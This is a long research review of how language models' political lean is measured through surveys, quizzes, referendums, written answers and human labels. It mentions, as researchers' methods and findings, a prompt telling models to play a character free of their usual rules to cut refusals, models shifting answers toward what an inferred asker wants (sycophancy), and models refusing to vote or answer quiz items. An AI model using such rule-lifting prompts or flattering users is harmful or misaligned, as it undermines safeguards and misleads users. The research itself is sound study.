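Peng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond partisan leaning*, tested 43 models without giving them a political persona and also found that most were left or centre-left. To reduce refusals, they added a second prompt that told each model to play a character free of its usual rules. A model's size and whether its developer had released it openly did little to predict its lean. The sample includes models from China, Europe and the Middle East, but they date the newest to September 2024.

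### What tuning does to the answers

Aldahoul and colleagues also compared base and tuned versions of three models: Falcon 3, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 7B. On the 2022 questions, the base versions of Falcon and Qwen scored near the political centre, while Llama was already moderately Democratic at −1.7. After tuning, all three scored about −2.75, close to the average strong Democrat. Qwen moved furthest, by 3.4 points, and Llama moved by only 1.0. They had to exclude a fourth model, Mistral Nemo, because its base version always chose whichever answer came first.

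This is stronger evidence about tuning than the 2023 comparison, because each pair shares the same underlying model. It is consistent with the leftward shift after tuning that Fulay and colleagues cite. But three pairs don't show that every company's tuning has this effect. The experiment also can't separate the effects of human feedback and the written examples developers also use.

Tuning also made the answers more ideologically consistent. The base models mixed liberal and conservative positions at least as much as the median voter does, while the tuned models were about as consistent as strong partisans. A base model's average can therefore be misleading when it falls near the centre, because it may come from a mix of left and right answers rather than moderate answers to each question.

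In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) found that the effect of tuning depends on the model's task. They tested three pairs of base and tuned models on 59 Pew questions about the economy. In one task, the model answered many times as a member of the public or of a group such as Republicans, and the researchers added up the answers. In the other, the model directly predicted what percentage of the group would choose each option.

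Base models were better than tuned models at answering as people would. Their average error, measured by Wasserstein distance, was between 0.42 and 0.46, compared with 0.57 to 0.70 for tuned models. Assuming that people split evenly among the options would have given an error of 0.58. Tuned models gave answers that were too uniform within each group and made the differences between groups about twice as large as they really were. Base models made those differences only about 70% as large as the real ones.

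Tuned models usually did better when asked to predict the percentages. Claude Opus 4.6, which the researchers tested only on this task, had an error of 0.27. A tuned model can predict fairly well how the public divides and still give one-sided answers when asked for its own. A model used as a rater may therefore give a better answer when asked to predict how Democrats and Republicans would judge a text than when asked for its own verdict.

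*Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026) reports that a model's estimates of average opinion were most accurate for moderates and less accurate toward both ends of the political spectrum. People at the ends are probably the most likely to object to a verdict on a contested text.

### Surveys across countries

American surveys can't show whether a model that resembles Democrats also resembles people in other countries. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2025) applied the OpinionQA formula to 144 questions from the World Values Survey, which covers 66 countries and regions. GPT-5 had the highest average alignment of the models tested, at 0.862. DeepSeek-R1's answers were close to those of people in the United States (0.897) and Chile (0.895) and furthest from those of people in Egypt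 (0.786) and Myanmar (0.788). They were not especially close to those of people in China, although a Chinese company made the model.

These scores are higher than those from 2023, but that doesn't prove models have become more representative. Liu and colleagues showed each model five examples, then asked it to write a percentage for every answer. This resembles the prediction task on which tuned models do well, and a model that spreads out its percentages avoids the penalty text-davinci-003 received for being nearly certain.

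*Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier study that found a similar tilt in five GPT models. Their values were closest to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Naming a country in the prompt improved the later versions' match for 71–81% of countries, but the Western tilt remained.

People within a country also differ. In *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) compared ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, with 50,116 respondents to the European Social Survey in 29 European countries and Israel. They scored each person's alignment with each model by how many steps apart their answers were, then averaged the scores by group.

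The widest gap between countries, from Sweden at the top to Bulgaria at the bottom, was 0.09. The gaps between countries hardly changed when the researchers adjusted for differences in age, income, religion and other traits. Within the population as a whole, Protestants scored about 0.05 higher than Muslims, and people who found it easiest to live on their household income scored about 0.04 higher than those who found it hardest. More educated people also scored higher. People on farms or in the countryside scored higher than people in big cities, so the results don't consistently favor wealthy city-dwellers.

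The study doesn't report alignment by left–right position, so it can't confirm that models lean left in Europe. Religious people's lower scores may come partly from questions about gender equality and same-sex couples, on which they tend to hold more traditional views. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest average score, 0.745, but it often chose the middle of the scale. This may have raised its score, because the middle is never more than half the scale away from anyone's answer.

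### Asking a model to answer as someone else

Personas still work imperfectly in newer models. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, tested three ways of including a country in the prompt, using 101 questions from the World Values Survey. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5.4's usual answers were 0.34 away from those of the country's people. Mentioning that the user came from the country reduced the distance by 0.007. Telling the model to answer as someone from there reduced it by 0.031, and asking it to predict such a person's answer reduced it by 0.073. Prediction also worked best for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3, while for Claude Sonnet 4.6 all three prompts had about the same small effect. Part of the remaining distance is unavoidable, because a single answer can't match everyone in a population whose members disagree with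 each other.

Studies disagree on whether translating the prompt improves a model's match with the public. Liu and colleagues found that asking in Chinese raised the average alignment with China from 0.812 to 0.837, about as much as a persona prompt in English did, and that combining the two raised it to 0.859. Wedgwood and colleagues found that changing only the language slightly worsened the match for three of the four models. The results may differ because Liu and colleagues asked for percentages, while Wedgwood and colleagues asked for one answer.

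Even when a persona moves the average in the right direction, the simulated people may be too alike. In *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive*, Fuentes-Jofre and Candia (2026) gave open models descriptions of real adults in Chile, France and Brazil and asked the models to choose between pairs of policy proposals, as those adults had done. They then mapped the real and simulated people by their choices. In the main comparisons, the variance among the simulated people was only 0.4–10.5% of that among the real ones.

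The models were also poor at predicting individuals. In Chile, they matched the real person's choice 51–57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Small changes in wording could also reverse the simulated political divisions. The descriptions gave each person's position on a left–right scale as a bare number. Labelling the ends of the scale "extreme left" and "extreme right" changed 28% of Qwen3-32B's Chilean choices and moved the correlation between the simulated and real left–right divisions over proposals from −0.44 to 0.41. A researcher who used the unlabelled scale to simulate conservative raters might have got answers closer to those of left-wing raters.

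A user's politics can affect a model's answers even without a persona prompt. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) reports that telling a model the user was liberal or conservative shifted its survey answers toward that side. In every model, ideology had the largest effect of any biographical detail tested. A survey that gives the model no information about the user may therefore not show how it answers someone who has revealed their politics.

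### From survey answers to verdicts

Surveys can show whose stated opinions a model resembles, on which topics, and by how much, but not how it will judge a text. Low alignment with conservatives also doesn't imply a skew against them. The alignment formula measures how far a model's answers are from a group's, but not in which direction, so a model can get a low score with conservatives because it assigns too much probability to answers that most of them share.

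Santurkar and colleagues left open whether alignment on multiple-choice questions would carry over to ordinary use, and later evidence suggests that it does so only in part. In *Framing the Narrative*, models answered the same political questions by choosing an option and by writing freely. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.58, and 70.6% of the pairs fell on the same political side. Aldahoul and colleagues gave five newer models political questions that real users had asked ChatGPT. Panels of judge models classified more of each model's replies as liberal than as conservative, but they classified most replies, between 64% and 80%, as neutral. The lean is thus weaker but still present when models write about politics, though the tested models were answering questions, not rating texts.

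## Whether the measured lean holds from one test to another

In most opinion surveys, language models lean left, but these surveys share a format in which the model chooses among fixed answers or estimates how people would choose. If the lean comes from the model and not the format, it should also appear in other kinds of test. Researchers have tried political quizzes, real referendums, short written answers and the judgment of ordinary readers. Most of these tests show a lean in the same direction, but its size and the models that lean most differ from test to test.

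### The Political Compass Test

The Political Compass Test is an online quiz from 2001. It has 62 propositions, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people", and people answer each with "strongly disagree", "disagree", "agree" or "strongly agree", with no neutral option. A weighted sum of the answers gives two scores from −10 to +10, one from economic left to right and the other from libertarian to authoritarian. Tuned models usually score in the libertarian-left quadrant.

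The best-known criticism comes from Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* They found 12 earlier studies that had given the test to language models, and in ten of them the researchers had pushed the models to pick one of the four answers. Without that push, the ten models that Röttger and colleagues tested often picked none. A version of Mistral 7B gave the most valid answers, to 76% of the propositions, while the four GPT models gave one valid answer in total. Most of the invalid answers included a statement that an AI has no personal opinions, and many set out arguments for both sides. The earlier studies had therefore recorded choices that many of these models would not normally make.

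Small changes in wording also moved the scores. GPT-3.5 scored −3.2 on the economic scale and −4.4 on the social scale when told to state its opinion, but −1.5 and −1.9 when asked how it perceived the propositions. That gap is larger than the one the test's website put between Joe Biden and Donald Trump in 2020. Still, both models in this experiment stayed in the libertarian-left quarter under all ten wordings.

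The same two models then wrote free text, such as a blog post, about each proposition. Each reversed its usual answer on about a third of them. Most of the changes on economic questions were toward the right, but every reversal was from agreement to disagreement, which looks more like a change in how readily the models agree with things than a change of politics. Röttger and colleagues concluded that researchers should make "local" claims about a model's behaviour in a particular setting and avoid "global" ones about its values.

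Those models are long out of date, but newer ones have similar problems. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) gave the test to eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models in 14 languages, with 300 combinations of wording, answer format, option order and other details. Most models leaned libertarian-left on average, but the phrasing of the instructions, the language and the answer format all significantly affected the scores.

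Debevc and colleagues also reconstructed the test's unpublished scoring formula by submitting 372 sets of random answers to its website. They found that only 18 propositions affect the economic score, 43 affect the social score, and one, about monopolies, affects neither. Switching between the two extreme answers on an economic proposition changes the score by 1.1 points on average, so a few unstable answers can noticeably change a model's position.

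The formula also makes scores near the centre hard to interpret. Random answers average to zero on both scales, so a model that doesn't understand the propositions can look moderate over many runs. In a single run, random answers give an economic score with a standard deviation of about 2 points, enough to make the same model look mildly left-wing or right-wing by chance. The smallest models scored near the centre, and Debevc and colleagues warn against calling them centrist.

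*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the test by citing research in which models leaned in the same direction on many different questionnaires. This is reasonable evidence for the direction of a model's lean, but it doesn't show how far the model leans. Another reason for caution is that scores in *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) changed significantly after further training on material that should have had little effect on a model's politics.

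### When the model knows who is asking

In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) tested whether the lean depends on who is asking. They gave six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the Political Compass Test, a shorter Pew quiz and 1,540 Pew survey questions. When the models had no information about the asker, all six leaned left on all three.

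They then repeated the 500 survey questions that most divided the parties, with one sentence added: "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." Without this sentence, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' on 70–77% of the questions. With it, the range fell to 14–43%. Five of the six models also moved to the right of the midpoint on the Political Compass Test. A matching sentence from a progressive Democrat had a much smaller effect, raising the range on the survey questions to 85–93%.

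Törnberg and Schimmel suggest that models treat an unidentified asker as someone who wants a left-leaning answer. When asked which answer the asker wanted to hear, the models chose the Democrats' preferred answer 75% of the time. When told to describe the asker, they nearly always named a researcher, pollster or academic. If so, part of the usual left lean is sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear.

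This explanation is plausible but unproven. Törnberg and Schimmel acknowledge that a model's report about the asker may not reflect what produces its answers. Introducing the asker as an academic researcher barely changed the results, which could mean that the models had already assumed this or that the information didn't affect their answers. The experiment does show that a single sentence about the asker can reverse the measured lean, so a rater's lean might change if its prompt named the newspaper or party that wanted the ratings.

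### The Swiss questionnaire and referendums

The Swiss study by Barmettler allows a closer comparison of stated positions with votes. In it, models leaned left on a questionnaire but not in referendums. The questionnaire, Smartvote, matches voters with candidates who give similar answers. One question is whether the country should introduce a minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month. Barmettler's prompts included arguments for and against each proposal and allowed four answers, from "yes" to "no".

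The 66 models he analysed clustered tightly on the centre-left. On the main left–right dimension, they varied less than politicians did within four of the six major parties. Neither a model's country of origin nor whether its developer had released it openly predicted its position. The result was broadly similar on a questionnaire from the 2022 Danish election, on which the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) describes popular chatbots as centrist or left of centre.

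For the 48 referendums, held between March 2021 and March 2026, Barmettler gave nine leading models the official information in four languages and at three levels of detail. In the main test, the models read a short German summary and voted yes or no. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused to vote on 98% of the referendums, which left eight usable models.

On Smartvote, these models agreed with the Social Democrats 4 percentage points more than with the Centre party. On the referendums, they agreed with the Centre's recommendations 22 points more often than with the Social Democrats'. Barmettler also compared each model's left–right position on Smartvote with how much more often it voted with the main left-wing party than with the main right-wing one. The correlation was −0.25 (p = 0.55), so he found no evidence that one predicted the other.

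Eight models are too few to show that there is no relationship. By the usual approximation, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.8 to +0.55. The models' Smartvote positions were also close together, which left little variation to predict from. The change in the overall pattern is stronger evidence, because agreement shifted away from the left in all eight models.

The cause of the shift is less clear. Barmettler suggests that models support progressive principles but become more cautious when they face concrete proposals with trade-offs. But the Smartvote test already included a concrete proposal, a minimum wage of 4,000 francs, and it gave the models arguments on both sides, which the referendum summaries did not. He also suggests that models are averse to change, which would move them away from left-wing parties because those parties more often recommend a yes vote. This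 fits Grok and Mistral, which voted no on most referendums, but the other six models voted yes about half the time.

Some models may also have been repeating results from their training data. GPT-5.4's answers matched the majority vote in 98% of the referendums. Barmettler argues that memorisation wouldn't explain why the models' answers matched the positions of centre parties, but it could if those parties were usually on the winning side. As evidence against memorisation, he found no significant drop in agreement with the public on referendums held after a model's release, although there were few of these.

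Language mattered much more for some models than for others. GPT-5.4 gave the same vote in all four languages on 98% of the referendums, while Mistral did so on only 50%. Mistral voted yes 17% of the time in German and 82% in Romansh, although it refused many of the Romansh questions. These differences didn't follow the actual divide between German-speaking and French-speaking voters.

### The Washington Post test

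People who ask a chatbot about politics usually get a written answer instead of a vote. *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, June 2026) describes a Washington Post test of such answers. The Post took its questions from an earlier academic study and told each model to answer in no more than 30 words, at a ninth-grade reading level. A reporter recorded whether each answer contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both.

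GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers. According to *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, from the news site The Decoder, the share was 70% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 43% for Claude Opus 4.8. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave arguments from both sides in 93% of its answers and only left-leaning ones in 7%. Grok 4.3's answers varied the most. Business Today reports that 40% gave only left-leaning arguments, 33% only right-leaning ones and 27% both.

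The Post asked every question five times and found the shares fairly stable, so chance is unlikely to explain the results. But repeating a prompt doesn't show how the models would answer a different one. OpenAI and Google said they could not reproduce the one-sided answers. Anthropic said the test did not reflect how most people use its products, and that Claude normally has more room for context.

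*Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, an article on the forum LessWrong, supports the objection about length. It repeats the test with two of the models and relaxes the conditions one at a time. The first row of the table gives the Post's figures, and the other rows give the article's.

| Conditions | GPT-5.5, only left | Claude Opus 4.8, only left |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's instructions | 80% | 43% |
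| No word limit | 62% | 17% |
| No system prompt | 34% | 9% |
| No system prompt or fringe questions | 16% | 0% |

It is hard to fit two sides of an argument into 30 words. The Post's instructions also called the answer an "essay", which may have encouraged the models to argue for one side, though the evidence for this is weaker. The last row leaves out questions on which fewer than 30% of Democrats took the left-leaning position or fewer than 30% of Republicans took the right-leaning one. One excluded question was whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory for resources. The Post's method counted an answer that argued only against conquest as left-leaning, although many Republicans would agree with it.

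An answer can present both sides and still favour one. The LessWrong author therefore had two newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, score the overall lean of the answers in the last row. They rated 67% of GPT-5.5's answers at least somewhat left of centre, but only 11% solidly left. They rated 81% of Claude's answers even-handed and 16% centre-left. The author checked samples by hand, but the scoring models came from the same companies as the models being scored, so a shared lean could have affected the results.

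### Slant as readers perceive it

The Post's questions came from a study by the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall. They showed Americans pairs of anonymous answers on political topics and asked them to judge the slant of each. The study collected 180,126 judgments from 10,007 people, covering 24 models and 30 topics, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025).

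Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that both Democrats and Republicans saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans perceived a stronger left slant than Democrats did, and saw it in models from all eight companies, while Democrats saw it in models from seven. The perceived slant of OpenAI's models was four times that of Google's. On average, models from Google and DeepSeek were statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

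In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall describes a later round with models released by late summer 2025. Readers rated Grok the most left-leaning, and Gemini was the only major model without a noticeable left slant. Democrats perceived a left slant in three of the five models. Readers of both parties rated answers higher in quality when they saw them as unslanted. Prompting the models to be neutral reduced the slant readers perceived.

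The Democrats' judgments make it hard to attribute the result to conservative distrust of AI companies. But readers can see a correct answer as biased, as Hall acknowledges, though this is less of a problem for questions that depend heavily on values, such as whether to abolish the death penalty. Hall also reports that language models' ratings of political slant often differ from people's. A company that uses a model to check its chatbot for slant may therefore miss what its users notice.

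### Comparing the tests

The tests define a left lean in different ways, and each has its own likely source of distortion.

| Test | What the model does | What counts as a left lean | Possible distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political Compass Test | Agrees or disagrees with propositions | Scores left of a fixed midpoint | Random answers can look moderate |
| Pew questions | Chooses survey answers | Answers closer to Democrats' | The model may adapt to the asker |
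| Smartvote | Answers policy questions | Positions closer to left-wing politicians' | Some models refuse to answer |
| Swiss referendums | Votes yes or no | Votes that match left-wing parties' advice | Caution or memory can look centrist |
| Washington Post test | Writes up to 30 words | Only left-leaning arguments | There is little room for a second side |
| Reader comparisons | Writes a longer answer | Readers perceive a left slant | Correct answers can seem slanted |

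These differences can change which models look most left-wing. Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 scored furthest left of the six models that Törnberg and Schimmel gave the Political Compass Test, though only slightly further left than three of the others. Yet readers judged Google's and DeepSeek's models closest to neutral in the first round of the reader study. Grok was the most left-leaning model in the later round but gave the most right-leaning answers in the Post's test. Model updates may explain some of this, since the researchers didn't all test the same versions.

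Another likely reason is that a model can choose the left-wing answer when a quiz makes it pick one, and still present both sides when it can write freely. The Post's method checks only whether both sides appear. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) makes a related criticism of questionnaires. If a model replies that it has no opinions, a researcher may record it as neutral, and if the researcher forces a choice, the answer may be a poor guide to what the model says in ordinary conversations.

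### What "leans left" can safely mean

For the models tested up to mid-2026, "leans left" can safely mean that a model usually takes the left's side more often than the right's when it takes a side on a political question and has no information about who is asking. The quizzes, surveys, written answers and reader judgments all support this for most models, but the Swiss referendums are an exception. The phrase shouldn't imply a fixed distance from the centre, because GPT-5.5's share of one-sided left-leaning answers ranged from 16% to 80% depending on the instructions and questions.

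In format, a multiple-choice quiz is closer to a rating task than an essay is, because a rater usually has to return a label or a number. Röttger and colleagues' objection that people rarely ask chatbots multiple-choice questions therefore applies less to raters. The similarity also makes sensitivity to wording a concern for ratings, since a small change in a rubric might alter verdicts, as a small change in a question altered GPT-3.5's scores.

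An overall score also hides differences between topics. *Large Language Models are often politically extreme, usually ideologically inconsistent* describes models' small overall lean as the net result of extreme positions that offset each other. Mistral Large, for example, leaned left on average but gave strongly conservative answers on policing, so using its average to predict its verdict on an article about the police would probably get the direction of the skew wrong.

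Debevc and colleagues looked for a link between politics and ratings by giving models political personas and asking them to detect hate speech and classify sentiment. In hate-speech detection, the personas had modest effects compared with those of model size and the group that the text targeted. The personas' effects also varied between tasks and datasets, so a position on the compass did not produce a predictable bias.

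## Model ratings checked against human labels and known answers

Researchers can check whether a model's political lean affects its ratings by having it rate texts that people have already labelled. If its mistakes mostly favour one side, the lean may be the cause. But the labels may be biased too, because the people who label political texts have political views. For some factual questions, researchers can partly avoid this problem by taking the correct answers from published research.

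### Left-leaning articles that a model called centrist

Lin and colleagues ran an early test of this kind on GPT-3.5. The model is long out of date, but later tests are just as hard to interpret, for the same reasons. One of their two datasets has 1,022 sets of three articles, which human labellers had marked as left, centre and right. The articles in each set cover the same event, so differences in which events left-wing and right-wing outlets choose to report can't explain the results. GPT-3.5 labelled 60.5% of the left articles "center".

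They measured the direction of the model's mistakes with two versions of a Bias Tendency Index:

$$\text{BTI-1} = \frac{\text{left articles called centre}}{\text{all left articles}} - \frac{\text{right articles called centre}}{\text{all right articles}}$$

$$\text{BTI-2} = \frac{\text{centre articles called right}}{\text{all centre articles}} - \frac{\text{centre articles called left}}{\text{all centre articles}}$$

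A positive BTI-1 or BTI-2 counts as a left lean, because a rater whose neutral point is left of centre would produce one. Suppose a rater reads 100 left, 100 centre and 100 right articles. It labels as centre 60 of the left articles and 45 of the right articles, so BTI-1 is 0.60 − 0.45 = 0.15. It labels 12 of the centre articles as right and 7 as left, so BTI-2 is 0.12 − 0.07 = 0.05.

GPT-3.5's actual scores on this dataset were 0.06 and 0.01. The first is much smaller than the 60.5% might suggest because the model also called roughly 55% of the right articles centre, a figure implied by the score. Its main fault was overusing the middle of the scale. It gave a left or right label to only 15.4% of the articles that leaned either way. Its other scores imply that it gave one of those labels to about 4% of the centre articles, so BTI-2 would have been close to zero whatever the model's politics.

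The six-point gap could also come from the articles themselves. If the left articles in the dataset expressed their politics more subtly, a neutral reader would mistake more of them for centrist. Lin and colleagues noticed something like this in a separate experiment, in which GPT-3.5 continued articles from their opening words. Left-leaning sentences tended to come late in the left articles, which were also longer than the right ones (1,111 tokens on average, against 794). GPT-3.5 had the whole text when it labelled articles, but it could still have given the late sentences too little weight if it relied heavily on the opening.

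The evidence doesn't settle which explanation is right. Weak cues in the articles should push every model in the same direction, yet Mistral 7B leaned right overall on the same task. This suggests a cause in the models, although Mistral and Llama 2 refused to answer or wrote something irrelevant in about 20% of tests. The results by topic are harder to explain by a general left lean. GPT-3.5's BTI-1 was +0.31 for articles about Obama's policies but −0.58 for media coverage of the Trump administration, where it was more likely to call right-leaning articles centre. Hostile coverage of Trump is probably easy to recognize as left-wing, which would produce a negative score even if the model had no right lean. Some of these topics contained only about 70 articles, so their scores are rough.

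Both explanations assume that the labels are correct. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that they treated the human labels as unbiased even though labelling is subjective. If the labellers marked some moderate articles as left-wing, GPT-3.5's centrist ratings of those articles were correct.

### Whose judgments the labels record

Labels are probably not politically neutral. *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection* (Wessel, Spinde and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which people's political and demographic characteristics predicted how they rated subjective material. One is *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap and colleagues, 2022), which is about how annotators' beliefs and identities affect toxic language detection. If most of a dataset's annotators share one political side's idea of toxicity, a model will look accurate when its ratings match that idea and skewed when they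 match the other side's.

In *NLPositionality*, Santy, Liang and colleagues (2023) measured whose judgments datasets and models match. They had 1,096 volunteers from 87 countries relabel 300 examples of possible hate speech and 300 descriptions of social behaviour from existing datasets. For each group of volunteers, such as women or people with a PhD, they averaged the labels for each text and correlated these averages with a model's verdicts.

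On hate speech, the original dataset and all four models agreed more with native English speakers (correlations of 0.33 to 0.70) than with other people (0.32 to 0.46). When GPT-4 judged whether behaviour was socially acceptable, its verdicts correlated at 0.74 with those of people who had lived longest in English-speaking countries and at 0.47 with those of people from African and Islamic countries.

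Part of that difference may come from the number of labels each group supplied. People from English-speaking countries supplied 8,289 labels for the 300 descriptions of behaviour, while people from African and Islamic countries supplied 316, or about one per description. One person's label is a noisy measure of what a group thinks, and noise lowers a correlation even if the model represents both groups equally well. The number of labels can't explain everything, since people from the Baltic countries supplied only 140 and the correlation between their labels and GPT-4's was 0.71.

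National and ethnic groups aren't political parties, so these results bear on political lean only indirectly. But they make it hard to treat agreement with human labels as evidence of neutrality without knowing who did the labelling. Santy and colleagues describe a post endorsing the claim that gender equality is a "Zionist plot". Jewish volunteers rated it as hate speech, Muslim volunteers rated it as not hate speech, and Christian volunteers were unsure on average. Each text received only about 17 labels from all groups together, so these ratings reflect the views of very few people, but a single label for the post can't match all three groups' ratings.

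### How the definition of bias changes a rating

Labels also depend on what the labellers think they are looking for. Wessel and colleagues tested this with four kinds of media bias: linguistic, gender, political and "context" bias, which includes leaving out relevant facts. For each kind, they defined three different concepts in a short and a long version, making 24 definitions in all. The concepts for political bias were favourable or hostile evaluation of a party, giving more coverage to one side's scandals than to the other's, and framing, as when an article reports that a government "caved" and reduced a fee instead of saying it responded to public concerns.

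They recruited 354 Americans, gave each of them one definition per kind of bias, and asked them to rate six articles on a scale from 1 to 6. The participants covered 300 articles in total, and four models rated all of them under all 24 definitions. The length of the definition made little difference to people's ratings, but the concept mattered for all four kinds of bias. The table shows the largest difference in average rating between any two concepts.

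| Rater | Political bias | Linguistic bias | Gender bias | Context bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.19 | 0.84 | 0.34 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4o | 0.76 | 1.47 | 0.96 | 0.73 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.40 | 1.13 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.50 | 1.25 | 0.06 | 0.74 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.37 | 1.08 | 0.59 | 0.71 |

The definition mattered least to people for political bias, which was also the kind of bias they agreed on most. Among people who used the same definition, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.56 for political bias and between 0.11 and 0.18 for the other three kinds. Americans seem to have a fairly stable shared idea of political bias, although 0.56 is below the usual minimum of 0.67.

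The models were more sensitive to the definition than people were in almost every case. For political bias, changing the concept moved GPT-4o's average rating four times as far as people's. Wessel and colleagues suggest that people bring a general idea of bias to the task, while models follow the wording more literally. Another possibility is that people paid less attention to the definition. They could reopen it while rating, but did so only 6.5% of the time for political bias.

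A model that takes wording literally is useful to someone with a precise definition in mind, but someone who types "is this biased?" and expects the ordinary meaning could get a different rating after a small change in phrasing. Users can't detect this from the models' stated confidence, which hardly varied even when the ratings did. For three of the four kinds of bias, including political bias, ratings shifted most for articles near the middle of the scale, which are the ones people are most likely to want a second opinion on.

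Changing the definition may make a rater harsher on both sides equally, without creating a political skew. The reported averages combine articles from left, centre and right outlets, so they can't show whether some definitions led to harsher ratings for one side. That seems possible, because the examples in a definition can favour one side. One of the long definitions of linguistic bias gives "undocumented immigrants" as the neutral alternative to "illegals". Some conservatives regard "undocumented" as a euphemism, and a model that learned from this example might rate their preferred terms as biased.

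Wessel and colleagues also report that participants' own politics had almost no effect on their ratings (less than 0.10 points). This result need not contradict the studies in which annotators' politics did matter, because it concerns how harsh people were on average across a politically mixed set of articles. A liberal who was harsh on right-wing articles and lenient on left-wing ones could have the same average as a conservative who did the reverse. Detecting that kind of skew would require comparing liberals' and conservatives' ratings separately for each side's articles.

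### When models agree with people as closely as people agree with each other

Models' ratings can agree very closely with people's. In *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news*, Dutta, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to score transcripts of American television news from 0 (strongly liberal) to 100 (strongly conservative). Three trained research assistants independently scored 250 segments of about 800 words each. The average weighted kappa was 0.87 between the model and the assistants and 0.88 among the assistants, a difference that could be due to chance. The model did equally well on segments that aired after its training data ended, so its scores probably didn't depend on having seen particular broadcasts in training.

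The task suits a language model, because recognizing which side a text favours is easier than deciding whether it is unfair. The choice of segments probably also raised agreement. Dutta and colleagues sampled evenly across GPT-4o's range of scores, so strongly partisan segments were more common in the sample than in the broadcasts as a whole. Raters seldom confuse a strongly liberal segment with a strongly conservative one, so including many of both raises kappa. This applies to people and models alike, so the comparison between 0.87 and 0.88 is fair, but neither figure measures agreement on ordinary segments.

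The result is very different on harder material. Banik, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and Model Perspectives*, had three researchers label headlines and Facebook posts about the Israel–Palestine conflict, using seven categories such as "biased against Palestine" and "biased against both". The researchers' kappa with each other was between 0.65 and 0.68, but GPT-5's kappa with their labels was only 0.338 when it received no guidelines.

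This comparison is somewhat unfair to the model, because the researchers had written guidelines and met every week to discuss difficult cases. GPT-5's agreement improved when its prompt included definitions of the categories. Banik and colleagues also report that the models they tested often failed to distinguish the views of a person quoted in a post from those of the post's author. A model with this problem could rate a neutral report of a politician's biased speech as biased.

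### What agreement can and cannot prove

High agreement with human labels shows that a model can apply a standard roughly as the labellers did. That may be all a newspaper needs if it wants to sort thousands of articles as its own editors would. High agreement is also evidence that the model's verdicts aren't mostly random and that it can follow at least some political writing.

A single agreement figure doesn't show which way the errors go. Suppose two raters each label 50 left and 50 right articles and match the human labels on 90 of the 100. One rater calls five left articles and five right articles centre, so its BTI-1 is zero. The other calls ten left articles centre and makes no mistakes on the right articles, so its BTI-1 is 0.20 and it is skewed relative to the labels.

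Agreement between the model and human raters can't reveal a lean they share. Dutta and colleagues acknowledge that their research assistants might have the same liberal lean that other researchers have reported in GPT-4o. A shared lean would affect one of their main findings, that over 90% of Fox News episodes were clearly conservative while only about 55% of MSNBC episodes were clearly liberal. If the model and the assistants both placed the neutral point left of centre, Fox News would look more extreme than it is and MSNBC more moderate.

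Of the 86,131 segments that GPT-4o scored, only nine fell between 0 and 9, the most liberal tenth of the scale. Dutta and colleagues attribute this to a lack of strongly liberal content on television, which may be correct, but a shared offset could also explain it. The best evidence for their view is that four other models, including Grok, agreed with the assistants about as well as GPT-4o did and reproduced the main findings. That makes an offset specific to GPT-4o unlikely, though the assistants' own politics could still affect the labels.

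The most direct remedy is to record the labellers' politics. If a model agrees equally well with Democrats and Republicans on texts from both sides, its ratings are not skewed toward either group. Where the two groups disagree, no model can match both, and the choice between them depends on one's standard of neutrality.

### Economic questions with published answers

Researchers can also test models without relying on human labellers by using factual questions. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning*, took 10,490 findings from leading economics and finance journals, each reporting whether one thing increased another, decreased it, had no significant effect or had mixed effects. They looked for findings on which supporters of government intervention and supporters of free markets would expect different results. For example, a supporter of free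 markets would expect a higher minimum wage to reduce employment, while a supporter of intervention might not.

There were 1,056 such cases. The published result matched the intervention side's expectation in 507 of them and the market side's in 371, for a total of 878. Lee and colleagues gave 20 models a description of each setting and asked them to predict the result. A model that checks economic claims for accuracy has to make the same judgments, so although this is not a rating task, one-sided errors here could lead to one-sided verdicts on politicians' claims about the economy.

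On average, the models were right 70.3% of the time when the intervention side was right and 59.8% of the time when the market side was. The gap favoured the intervention side in 17 of the 20 models. It was largest on healthcare (20.2 percentage points) and only 1.0 point on trade. It persisted when the researchers reworded the prompt.

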